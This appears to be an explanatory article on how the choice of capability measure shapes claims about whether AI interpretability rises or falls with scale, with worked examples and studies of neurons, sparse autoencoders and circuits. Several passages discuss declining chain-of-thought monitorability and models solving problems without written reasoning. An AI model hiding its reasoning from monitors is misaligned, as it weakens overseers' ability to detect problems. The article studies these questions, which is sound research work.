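# Which measure of capability to use when asking how interpretability changes with scale

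## What does it mean to say that interpretability changes with scale?

An AI model's interpretability is how well people can work out, with given tools and effort, what the model computes internally and why it acts as it does. This takes work because modern models are trained rather than written line by line. Engineers set up a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units (neurons), and an automatic training procedure adjusts the connections between them until the network does its task well. *The Story So Far* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as "grown, not built". Whoever runs such a model can inspect every connection and neuron and may still not know what the model is computing. Transparency is a broader term for how much of a model's workings people can see by any route, including the reasoning that many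 models now write out before they answer.

People disagree about whether models become easier or harder to understand as they improve. *Interpretability team priorities update*, written by Jack Lindsey (2026) for the AI company Anthropic, reports a growing concern that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models become more capable, because more of the thinking will happen internally. By contrast, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that all four of its interpretability metrics improved over a thousandfold range of training computation. Both can be true, because Lindsey's concern is with written reasoning in commercial models, and with capability in a loose sense. The paper covers models fitted with an extra module to keep their internal concepts readable, and it measures scale in arithmetic operations. Any claim that interpretability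 changes with scale relies on a measure of interpretability and a measure of capability, and people often leave the second one vague.

### Olah's curve

The best-known claim of this kind is a curve that Chris Olah drew for a talk in about 2017. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts Olah among the first to attempt a systematic research programme on the insides of neural networks. The curve reached a wider audience when the safety researcher Evan Hubinger published it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), with an account of the thinking behind it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Olah called the account "pretty accurate" in a comment on the post.

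The vertical axis is interpretability and the horizontal axis is "model strength". The curve starts high, dips, climbs to a peak around human performance and then declines again. At the far left are models like linear regression, which multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results, so a person can read the coefficients directly. Slightly stronger models are harder to interpret. Olah's explanation, as Hubinger gives it, is that they lack the capacity to express the concepts their task requires, so they use confused substitutes that only partly match those concepts. For example, a network too small to represent "dog" might rely on a mix of fur texture, grass and collars. More powerful models can represent the proper concepts, so their concepts become crisper. Olah expected this to continue until about human-level performance, after which the concepts would stay crisp but become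 alien.

The curve slopes downward where models learn "alien" concepts, which people may still be able to understand. These concepts are extremely useful once learned but "take more and more effort to understand". Under Hubinger's post, a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person, would sit on the curve. Olah could only speculate without examining the program, but replied that it must have abstractions that human players lack, and hoped that people could still grasp them. Hubinger doubted that the slope was a fact about the models, and called it an artifact of having an unaided human inspect them. With an "amplified" overseer, roughly a human working with AI help, interpretability might keep rising or level off somewhere high.

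"Model strength" has no unit. No obvious test would rank linear regression, an image classifier and a Go program against one another, and even among language models the placing is guesswork. *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, a later discussion thread, suggests that GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, might sit near the bottom of the dip, with much bigger models somewhat further along at an uncertain point. Human performance is the only landmark on the axis, but it doesn't fix a point either. As the same thread points out, GPT-3 was already superhuman in some respects and plainly below human level in others.

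### The evidence behind the curve, and Olah's own doubts

Olah never offered the curve as a finding. In a comment on that thread, Olah asked people not to take the graph too seriously and described it as a vague intuition "which may or may not be true". What lay behind it was experience with a run of image classifiers, networks that name what a picture shows:

- A linear classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is easy to understand. It has one weight for each pairing of a pixel with a digit, and a person can display the weights as a picture.
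- With a single hidden layer, a row of neurons between the pixels and the answer, an MNIST classifier becomes very hard to understand.
- Large convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across the picture, are perhaps slightly easier. Olah had in mind ones that learned from MNIST or from CIFAR, a collection of tiny colour photographs. Some of their detectors look sensible.
- AlexNet, a landmark photograph classifier from 2012, is noticeably clearer. Quite a few of its neurons respond to things a person can name.
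- InceptionV1, which Google researchers built two years later, seems clearer still.

Olah describes these as qualitative impressions, neither rigorous nor systematic. From the top of the list to the bottom, the networks gain layers, change design, become more accurate and learn from harder and more varied pictures, so a trend along the list could reflect any of these changes.

In a later review of Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan found the evidence from image classifiers weak for a different reason. The classifiers' concepts look close to human ones from outside, but it is hard to reason about them with confidence without knowing how a network builds a "concept". When researchers search widely enough for the image that most activates a given neuron, they get bizarre, unrecognizable pictures. Filan also pointed out that even if a system uses concepts that people would find easy, people may be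 unable to extract them. Human brains are full of concepts that humans understand, yet neuroscientists still struggle to recover the details from the wiring. This second point seems right, and it is why a definition of interpretability has to mention tools and effort.

Olah suspected that the trend, if real, has a mix of quite a few causes, and listed several possibilities besides limited capacity. One is overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training examples instead of general patterns, producing features that make little sense to a person. AlexNet and InceptionV1 learned from ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs that may leave less opportunity for extreme overfitting, so their interpretability may be due more to the data than to the models.

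Another candidate is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Superposition would explain such neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studied it in small networks trained on artificial data. In one case, a network had to represent five features with only two numbers, as directions in a plane. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, it represented more than two by giving them directions that were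 not at right angles. Features stored this way interfere with each other, but the interference does harm mainly when several occur at once, which seldom happens with rare features.

Olah thought that later image models might, for some reason, have less superposition, for example because a network with more neurons can have less need to share them among features. One cause may also lead to another. A feature that detects one very specific training example is nearly always off, which makes it ideal for superposition, so overfitting could make a network unreadable by increasing superposition. A weak model's odd heuristics might also be in superposition. Or the whole pattern may be specific to vision models, or just to the ones Olah studied.

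These explanations suggest different measures for the horizontal axis. If limited capacity causes the dip, parameter count or measured skill should track it reasonably well. If overfitting causes it, the amount and difficulty of the training data matter as much as network size, and two networks of equal size could be far apart on the curve. If superposition causes it, the relevant quantity is the ratio of features to neurons, which none of the usual capability measures provides.

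### Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, was not convinced that the dip exists for language models, nearly all of which now use a network design called the transformer. In an exchange reproduced in the same thread, Nanda said that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, "which is completely unlike images". Tiny image models had turned out to be really hard to interpret. Olah's experience supports the point about images. In 2019, looking back on several years of false starts, Olah named visualizing really small networks as one of the dead ends.

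Nanda's correspondent answered that the curve starts high, so it already allows for clear tiny transformers, and that the big language models may not be past the dip yet. Someone else in the thread placed the peak of simplicity at something like a sparse bag-of-words model, which records which words occur in a text but not their order, with every model so far moving deeper into the dip. That may be right, but a defender can explain any fall in interpretability as language models grow by placing those models on the left-hand slope, so no such fall can count against the curve. The disagreement would be testable only if the horizontal axis had a unit and someone stated the value at which the climb should begin.

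One participant, who had found a tiny network for modular addition (clock arithmetic) very clean, guessed that language and images differ because discrete inputs such as words and digits lend themselves to tidy logical algorithms. An image network has to use many parameters just to turn pixels into something meaningful. Olah again attributed the difference mainly to superposition, because the features of language models seem to be much sparser than those of vision models, meaning that each one is present in a smaller share of inputs.

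Another suggestion in the thread was to plot the total amount of capability that people understand on the vertical axis, since tiny transformers may seem interpretable because they do so little. In a made-up example, researchers can explain 9 of a small model's 10 skills and 200 of a large model's 1,000. The share they understand falls from 90% to 20%, while the number of skills they understand grows more than twentyfold.

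### Candidates for the horizontal axis

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly the strengths of its connections. A model's size usually means how many parameters it has. This number is fixed before training starts, so it doesn't measure what the model learns.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training. For a standard pretraining run, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, it is roughly

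C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the words or word fragments that the model reads and predicts. The 6 arises because each parameter costs about two operations per token when the network makes a prediction and about four more when the training procedure works out the correction. Steerling, a model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, has 8 billion parameters and learned from 1.35 trillion tokens. A standard run of that size takes about 6.5 × 10²² operations. For comparison, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ each, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*. That ceiling is some 1,500 times the Steerling figure.

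Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any later training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that word after seeing the first three. The model's overall loss is the average over all tokens. A model that gave two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 would have losses of 0.69 and 1.39 on them, for an average of 1.04. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, here about 2.8, as if the model were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity on behalf of OpenAI as a measure for comparing different developers' models.

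Pretraining loss doesn't reflect post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. The largest part is reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn at this stage, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and be helpful assistants. Two models with the same pretraining loss can therefore have very different capabilities.

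A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right. Benchmarks measure finished models, including the effects of post-training, but they stop distinguishing between models once scores approach the maximum. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success on a benchmark that asks AI systems to reproduce results went from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. A capability index is meant to avoid this problem by combining a model's scores on many benchmarks into one estimated number, which is meaningful only in comparison with other models' numbers. In the table that accompanies Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro has an index of about 154, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4.

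Human-relative measures compare a model with people, using either a percentile among experts or the time a task takes a skilled person. The evaluation organisation METR uses task time. Anthropic reports that METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

Another, narrower candidate is no-CoT capability, which is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out any reasoning (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, according to Lindsey. This capability clearly bears on how much an observer can learn by reading what the model writes.

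### Candidates for the vertical axis

Researchers also measure interpretability in several ways, and four kinds matter here.

The oldest measure of interpretability is human judgement of single units. Researchers take one neuron, or some other small component, show people the inputs that activate it most, and ask them what it responds to or how it will respond to new inputs. Olah's ranking of image classifiers was an informal version of this.

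Other researchers measure circuits, which are groups of components that jointly carry out some computation. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, an overview of the field, describes splitting a model into interacting parts, stating what each part computes, and checking by experiment that the parts have the effects claimed for them. Researchers can then measure how large the recovered circuit is, or how completely it accounts for the model's behaviour. Gabriel Goh, a colleague of Olah's at OpenAI in 2019, gave a demanding standard of completeness, under which the interpretable version must be able to replace the original network with no loss of accuracy. A complete account can take a lot of reading. Olah thought that a faithful translation of a network into code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, which has millions of lines.

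Models can also report on their own internals. To test these reports, researchers might plant a known concept in a model's internal activity, ask the model what it notices, and compare its answer with what they planted. This measure of interpretability is hard to separate from capability, because a more capable model is likely to be better at answering all kinds of questions, including questions about itself.

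The last kind is the readability of written reasoning. Researchers use the term monitorability for how well an observer can tell relevant facts about a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. Studying this takes little work because nobody has to examine the network's internals, but the method works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. Lindsey cites OpenAI as saying that observers can tell less from GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought than from that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison covers only what the two models write, so it doesn't show whether Astra's neurons or circuits are any harder to read than Sol's.

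## Can a different capability measure reverse the conclusion?

A different capability measure can reverse the conclusion, but only if it ranks the models in a different order. Suppose researchers plot models' interpretability scores against one capability measure, then replot them against another. Each point keeps its height and moves only sideways. If both measures rank the models identically, the points also stay in the same left-to-right order, so interpretability still rises and falls between the same models and peaks at the same one.

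For a smooth curve, write the interpretability score as h(a), where a is a model's value on measure A, and let measure B be b = f(a), with f always increasing. The slope of the redrawn curve is

h′(a) / f′(a)

where a prime marks a rate of change. Since f′(a) is positive, the slope keeps its sign and reaches zero at the same models, so peaks and dips survive. Its size does not. The curvature of the redrawn curve is (h″f′ − h′f″) / f′³, which can have the opposite sign to h″ anywhere except at a peak or dip, where h′ is zero. A decline that gets steeper on one measure can therefore level off on another.

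### What changes when the order stays the same

The same interpretability scores can show a steady decline when plotted against one capability measure and a decline that has nearly stopped when plotted against another. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capability index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer) came out in September 2024. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Plotted against the index trend, a hypothetical interpretability score that drops 5 points every year from late 2024 onwards is a straight line that loses about 0.36 points per index point. Plotted against the loss trend, it loses 2.3 points for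 each 0.01 of improvement until February 2026, and only 0.3 points afterwards.

A model's distance from a threshold depends just as much on the scale used to measure it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) gives 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If the threshold is one working month, or about 10,000 minutes, Opus 4.6 has covered 7% of the distance in minutes. Measured in doublings from one minute, it has covered 71%, or about 9.5 of the 13.3 doublings needed.

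Lewis points out an odd consequence of measuring capability in minutes: the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On Epoch AI's index, the same step is 5 points, compared with 24 points from the original GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Lewis considers the graphs of the index and of time horizon "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis", and argues that existing measures can rank models but can't establish how much better one is than another. If that is right, any measure that ranks models correctly can support the claim that interpretability peaks and then falls. Claims that interpretability is falling faster, or that we are halfway to the peak, also require an argument that the size of differences on the scale is meaningful.

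### Four models in two orders

Pretraining loss and capability indexes do not always rank models in the same order. Replying to OpenAI's proposal to track loss, Kaplan listed OpenAI's published losses alongside scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. The Japanese site oaoage tabulates several of these pairs in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The interpretability scores in the last column of the table below are invented.

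| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Interpretability (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 50 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 70 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 60 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 40 |

Ordered by index score, the models have interpretability scores of 50, 70, 60 and 40. Interpretability peaks at GPT-4.5 and then declines, much like the right-hand part of Olah's curve. Ordered by loss, from worst to best, GPT-4o and o1 tie for worst, with interpretability scores of 50 and 60, followed by o3 with 40 and GPT-4.5 with 70. In this order, interpretability dips and then rises. A straight line through the four points slopes down as the index score rises (about 0.4 interpretability points lost per index point) and up as loss improves (about 7 points gained for each 0.01 of improvement).

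The conclusion reverses because the two measures put different models in the middle. Across any three models, interpretability peaks if the middle model has the highest score, dips if it has the lowest, and otherwise follows a steady trend. The index puts o1 between GPT-4.5 and o3, so the scores decline steadily from 70 to 60 to 40. Loss puts o3 between o1 and GPT-4.5, so the scores dip from 60 to 40 before rising to 70.

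The two measures disagree here because OpenAI improved these models at different stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and so does not change the pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 has the best pretraining of the four but is not a reasoning model.

The index order is fairly secure. Epoch AI's separate public index gives 128.8, 137.6, 142.7 and 147.1 for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, with 90% intervals that do not overlap. The gaps differ from Anthropic's, so the drop from o1 to o3 is steeper on Epoch AI's scale, but the peak stays at GPT-4.5. The loss order is less secure, since only 0.002 separates o3 from GPT-4o and o1. If those three are treated as tied, the dip disappears, leaving a cluster averaging 50 followed by a rise to 70. That still contradicts the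 index, though the whole rise then depends on GPT-4.5.

A trend in interpretability can also be hard to see when models have nearly equal loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but index scores of 130, 133 and 140. On a graph of interpretability against loss, their points line up almost vertically, so even a perfectly regular change in interpretability from one model to the next would look like scatter.

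### A peak that came from the horizontal axis

Double descent is a real example from statistics of a peak that depends on the horizontal axis. According to textbooks, as a model gains parameters, its error on new data first falls and then rises, because the model starts to memorize its training examples. In double descent, the error peaks and then falls again as the model gains more parameters. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) re-examines what the horizontal axis measures in the best-known demonstrations outside neural networks.

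One demonstration used decision trees, which sort examples into "leaves" by a series of questions. The original researchers first gave a single tree more and more leaves. A tree can't usefully have more leaves than there are training examples, so once it reached its maximum, they raised the parameter count by adding trees and averaging the predictions. Curth and colleagues varied the two separately. Adding leaves with the number of trees fixed gave an ordinary error curve with at most one dip, and adding trees with the number of leaves fixed only reduced the error. Double descent appeared exactly where the experiment switched from leaves to trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching at a different point. In a linear regression experiment, they produced as many peaks as they liked by switching back and forth between two ways of adding parameters.

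They then replaced the raw parameter count with an estimate of how many parameters a model effectively uses when it predicts on unseen inputs. Once a model fits its training data perfectly, adding parameters no longer raises this effective count. When they plotted error against the effective count, the double descent curves became ordinary U-shapes. These results cover trees, boosting (which builds trees in sequence, each correcting the last) and linear regression, and don't establish what happens in neural networks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) raises the same doubt about the axis in deep learning, noting that parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity for non-linear models.

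Olah's list of image classifiers also switches to convolutional networks partway along, just after its low point, the network with a single hidden layer. The dip could therefore be an artifact of the switch. Testing this would require scaling up one kind of network on one dataset across the whole range.

### Pooling model families

Even with a single agreed measure, a trend can reverse when researchers put different model families on one graph. In an invented example, family A has models at 110, 120 and 130 on some index, with interpretability scores of 50, 45 and 40. Family B has models at 130, 140 and 150, with scores of 75, 70 and 65. Within each family, interpretability falls by 5 points for every 10 points of index. A line fitted to all six models rises by 5.5 points for every 10, because the family with the stronger models also has the higher interpretability scores.

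This is Simpson's paradox, which Colin Blyth named in 1972 after Edward Simpson's 1951 paper (*Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, 2021). Image models may be a real example. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found that smaller and weaker convolutional networks usually have less interpretable components, which suggests that interpretability rises with capability. But vision transformers, which apply the design of language models to images, also usually scored low. If the transformers in a sample are also its strongest models, pooling them with the convolutional networks could flatten or reverse the trend.

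Families of language models can differ greatly. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied the tendency of small models to repeat a tool call that has just failed. Within a family, the tendency was milder in the larger model in both test environments. Across families, it could differ by several nats between two models of similar size (one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability). The paper therefore bases its claim about scale on the comparison within families. The pooled line is of little use for prediction, since the extrapolated threshold ranged from 20 billion to 79 billion parameters depending on which model was left out.

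Two model families can show opposite effects. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested whether models abandon an answer when a user pushes back. Simple disagreement had a stronger effect than emotional pressure on the two Qwen models but a weaker one on Llama-8B, so an average over both families would not describe either. Rates pooled across questions also disagreed with comparisons made within each question, and the pooled rates are misleading, according to the paper.

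Whether to compare models within families or pool them depends on the question. The trend within a series helps predict whether its next model will be harder to read, but finding out whether the models people use today are more readable than those of 2023 requires the pooled comparison, because a shift from one family to another is part of the answer.

### Predicting interpretability without causing it

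A capability measure can also correlate closely with interpretability without affecting it. Developers tend to increase parameters, data and reinforcement learning together, so if one of them affects interpretability, interpretability will correlate with all three and with release date. Any of Olah's rival explanations for the dip, such as overfitting or superposition, could be the real cause of a curve plotted against "model strength".

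This is harmless as long as the usual pattern holds and nobody acts on the graph. But suppose bigger models have been more readable only because they were trained on more varied data. A developer who trains a bigger model on the old data, hoping for clearer features, won't get them.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled pictures, and four were "foundation models", general-purpose networks such as CLIP and DINOv3. A sparse autoencoder split each network's activity into separate features, and people tried to predict where in a new image a feature would respond and to describe what it stood for. In 13,400 responses from 377 participants, the foundation models were consistently less interpretable than label-trained models of the same size. Size can't explain that gap, so something about the training probably does. The paper also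 found no correlation between interpretability and performance on any benchmark it examined, but with six models, only a correlation above about 0.8 would have stood out from chance.

Experiments that change one thing at a time are better evidence. SemanticLens altered the training procedure directly. A penalty that keeps most neurons inactive improved interpretability overall. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made concepts clearer but also more redundant. Neither change increases scale, and a graph of interpretability against any capability measure would show neither effect.

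Finding a cause may also require splitting the vertical measure into parts. *Feedback That Backfires* found that larger models repeat failed calls less, and it split the effect into a part due to copying and a part that depends on the error message's meaning. Only the copying part explained the trend. Larger models copied less, but they were no better at reading the error.

### The share understood and the total understood

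Part of the disagreement about scale is over what to plot on the vertical axis. If researchers can explain a share s of a model's K skills, the total they understand is s × K. This total grows whenever K grows by a larger factor than s shrinks. In the earlier made-up example, K grew a hundredfold while s shrank by a factor of only 4.5, so the total rose, but the number of unexplained skills also rose, from 1 to 800.

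So the amount we understand and the amount we don't can both be larger than ever for the same models. The total is a fair measure of progress for someone studying how networks represent ideas, but the 800 seems more relevant than the total or the share to someone worried that a model has a dangerous ability nobody has noticed.

A claim about the total understood also needs a real count, for example of features, circuits or tasks. A capability index doesn't provide one, because its zero point is a convention. Lewis notes that GPT-5 first scored 2.7 on Epoch AI's index and now scores 150, because Epoch AI changed the scale. Suppose a model that scores 100 is 60% understood and one that scores 150 is 45% understood. Multiplying each score by its percentage gives 60 and 67.5, so the second model has the higher total. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing about the models, but the products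 become 120 and 112.5, so the second model now has the lower total.

### Tests for a capability measure

A good horizontal axis for these graphs should pass six tests. Probably no current candidate passes them all.

- It should mean the same thing for every model family. Average loss per token does not. As Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out, Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss on each token even when they predict a text no better.
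- For forecasting, it should be available before training or early in it. Parameter count and planned compute are. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* fitted trends to smaller training runs and from them predicted the loss of the 8-billion-parameter Steerling to within 0.11 nats. An index score arrives only after someone has put a working model through the benchmarks.
- It should have room at both ends. A score of zero rarely means that a model has no ability at all, and full marks rarely mean mastery. Models that have reached the maximum all share one horizontal position, so any change in interpretability among them looks like a cliff.
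- It should be hard to game, above all if regulators or developers attach limits to it. Kaplan's objection to loss, as the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reports it in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that developers could make the number look worse at almost no cost, without weakening the model.
- It should be independent of the interpretability score. Overlap can come in through the tools. SemanticLens relies on existing AI models such as CLIP to score interpretability automatically, and newer, stronger versions of CLIP agree better with human judgement. If researchers score each year's networks with that year's tool, part of any trend belongs to the tool.
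- It should be close to whatever drives interpretability. If superposition is the cause, the ratio of features to neurons would be a better axis than any measure of skill. For written reasoning, the natural choice is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing anything down. But closeness pulls against independence, because a model that can solve a problem silently is nearly by definition one whose written reasoning can leave the solution out. Anyone who plots monitorability against this ability should at least use separate problems to measure each.

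## What do parameter count and training compute reveal?

Parameter count and training compute are the most convenient measures to plot interpretability against, because developers settle both before training starts. Studies that use them have found interpretability rising, falling and staying flat. The results differ partly because researchers used different measures of interpretability, and partly because the models they compared often differed in more than size.

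### Single units in image models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) examines whether years of growth in image models had made their individual units (single neurons or pattern detectors) easier to understand. There was some reason to expect this. Models that learn from larger datasets make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features people would recognize, and larger networks may have less superposition.

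The nine models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images. The researchers picked 84 units at random from each model. For each unit, crowd workers saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Random guessing would be right half the time. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

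People answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model when the examples were photographs. No model beat GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did worse. The researchers also plotted these scores against the models' ImageNet accuracy, which ranged from about 60% to 85%. The line was still flat for photographs, but interpretability declined as accuracy rose when the examples were synthetic images, which a computer generates to activate a unit as strongly as possible.

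GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the clearest network on Olah's list, so this study starts roughly where the rise in clarity that Olah described ended. It can't show whether clarity dips in smaller networks, but its results are evidence against the idea that a further thirteenfold increase in parameters makes units clearer. GoogLeNet may have had an advantage with the synthetic images, because researchers had developed the method for making them mostly on that network. Zimmermann and colleagues tuned the main settings separately for each model to reduce this bias, and that bias can't explain the results with photographs.

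The 80% figure also overstates how interpretable all nine models are. The two new pictures were the most extreme ones available for each unit, which made the task as easy as possible. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with pictures from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activity. Scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples they fell almost to chance. People apparently understood what a unit responds to most, but much less about how it behaves the rest of the time. Model size could still affect scores on less extreme pictures, since nobody tested the other seven models on them.

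### Larger language models, same tool

Early evidence suggested that language models become less interpretable with scale. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 in place of the crowd workers. GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron was active and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A separate GPT-4 "simulator" then used only that explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of some text. The score was mostly the correlation between predicted and real activity.

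The researchers did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of them, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, reported that the technique works poorly for larger models. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) write in *Automated Interpretability*, their class notes on this research, that explanation scores "plummet" as the explained model grows.

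It isn't clear that size itself causes the lower scores. OpenAI suggested that later layers may be harder to explain, and scores did fall with depth inside GPT-2. Larger models usually have more layers, so a trend across sizes could be a trend across depths. Scores also depend on the unit being explained. In one experiment, the researchers searched for directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons, that were easy to explain. In the layer they examined, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for neurons. The researchers selected the directions for being explainable, so their average doesn't measure how readable a typical direction is. But it does show that a layer can contain readable features even when its neurons score poorly. If larger models have more superposition, neuron scores would fall even if the features stayed equally clear.

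The scores also depended on which model wrote the explanations. More capable models did better, but even GPT-4 did worse than people. So the fall with size shows what happens when the models being explained grow and the explainer stays the same. For forecasting, it is probably more useful to know whether scores still fall when the explainer grows too.

Sparse autoencoders are a tool for getting around the problem of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activity, which is a long list of numbers x, and rewrites it as a combination of a few features from a much larger catalogue. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a version that works in two steps:

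z = TopK(W₁(x − b))

x̂ = W₂z + b

The first step calculates a strength for each of the n features in the catalogue, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The second step adds up the remaining features to make x̂, a reconstruction of the original activity. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to minimize the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between x and x̂.

Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a series of OpenAI models of increasing size, up to GPT-4, with k, the number of active features per token, fixed at 32. Larger models needed autoencoders with more features to reach the same error, and adding features reduced the error more slowly. All the models shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, so this is better evidence about the effect of size than a comparison of unrelated models.

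Its implications for interpretability are less certain. A larger model may have more features, each as easy to understand as before. The fixed limit of 32 features per token may also put larger models at a disadvantage. If a larger model uses more features on each token, the autoencoder has to leave more of them out, however many features it has in total.

A longer catalogue of features takes more work. For GPT-4, the number of tokens an autoencoder needed before it stopped improving grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. The compute needed to process each token grows about in proportion to n, so total compute grows roughly as n^1.65, and doubling the number of features slightly more than triples the compute. People would then have to work out what the extra features mean.

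Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features, on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activity. To measure how much it missed, they replaced the real activity at one layer of GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on a more common measure, the share of the damage from deleting the layer's activity that the reconstruction avoids. Deleting the activity does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well, so they preferred to express the loss in compute. Compute here is a unit for the vertical axis, and the loss looks much larger in compute than in the percentage.

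### Does architecture matter more than size?

Counting circuit components gives a different view of size. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, Venkatesh (2026) counted them in two families of language models on three tasks. In the names task, the model completes a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. In the repetition task, it continues a sequence of random tokens that it has already seen once. In the third task, it recalls facts, such as the capital of France.

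Venkatesh studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token's position to another's. For each task, Venkatesh switched off heads one after another, in an order chosen to reduce performance the most, until performance had fallen by 80%. If this takes only a few heads, the circuit is concentrated and should be easier to find.

The Pythia models use standard attention, in which every head has its own keys and values. Keys help determine which tokens a head attends to, and values hold the information it carries. The Qwen2.5 models use grouped query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, a design developers adopted to make models cheaper to run. The table gives the number of heads that Venkatesh had to switch off. The total number of heads is the number of layers times the number of heads per layer.

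| Model | Total heads | Names | Repetition | Facts the whole family knows | Facts this model knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | no circuit found | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Results differ far more between the families than between sizes of Qwen2.5. At about 1.5 billion parameters, disrupting shared facts takes 50 heads in Pythia and 1 in Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5-7B also has more concentrated circuits than Pythia-1.4B on all three tasks, despite being five times larger. A plot of all six models against parameter count would mostly show the difference between the families.

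Within Pythia, the direction of the trend depends on which facts the models have to recall. On the 84 facts that all three models can recall, the count falls from 135 to 50 and then rises to 93 as size increases. When each model is tested on the facts that it can recall, the count falls from 135 to 36 to 4, so circuits appear to become much more concentrated with size. But larger models can recall more facts, so the questions they are tested on in this second comparison are different and harder.

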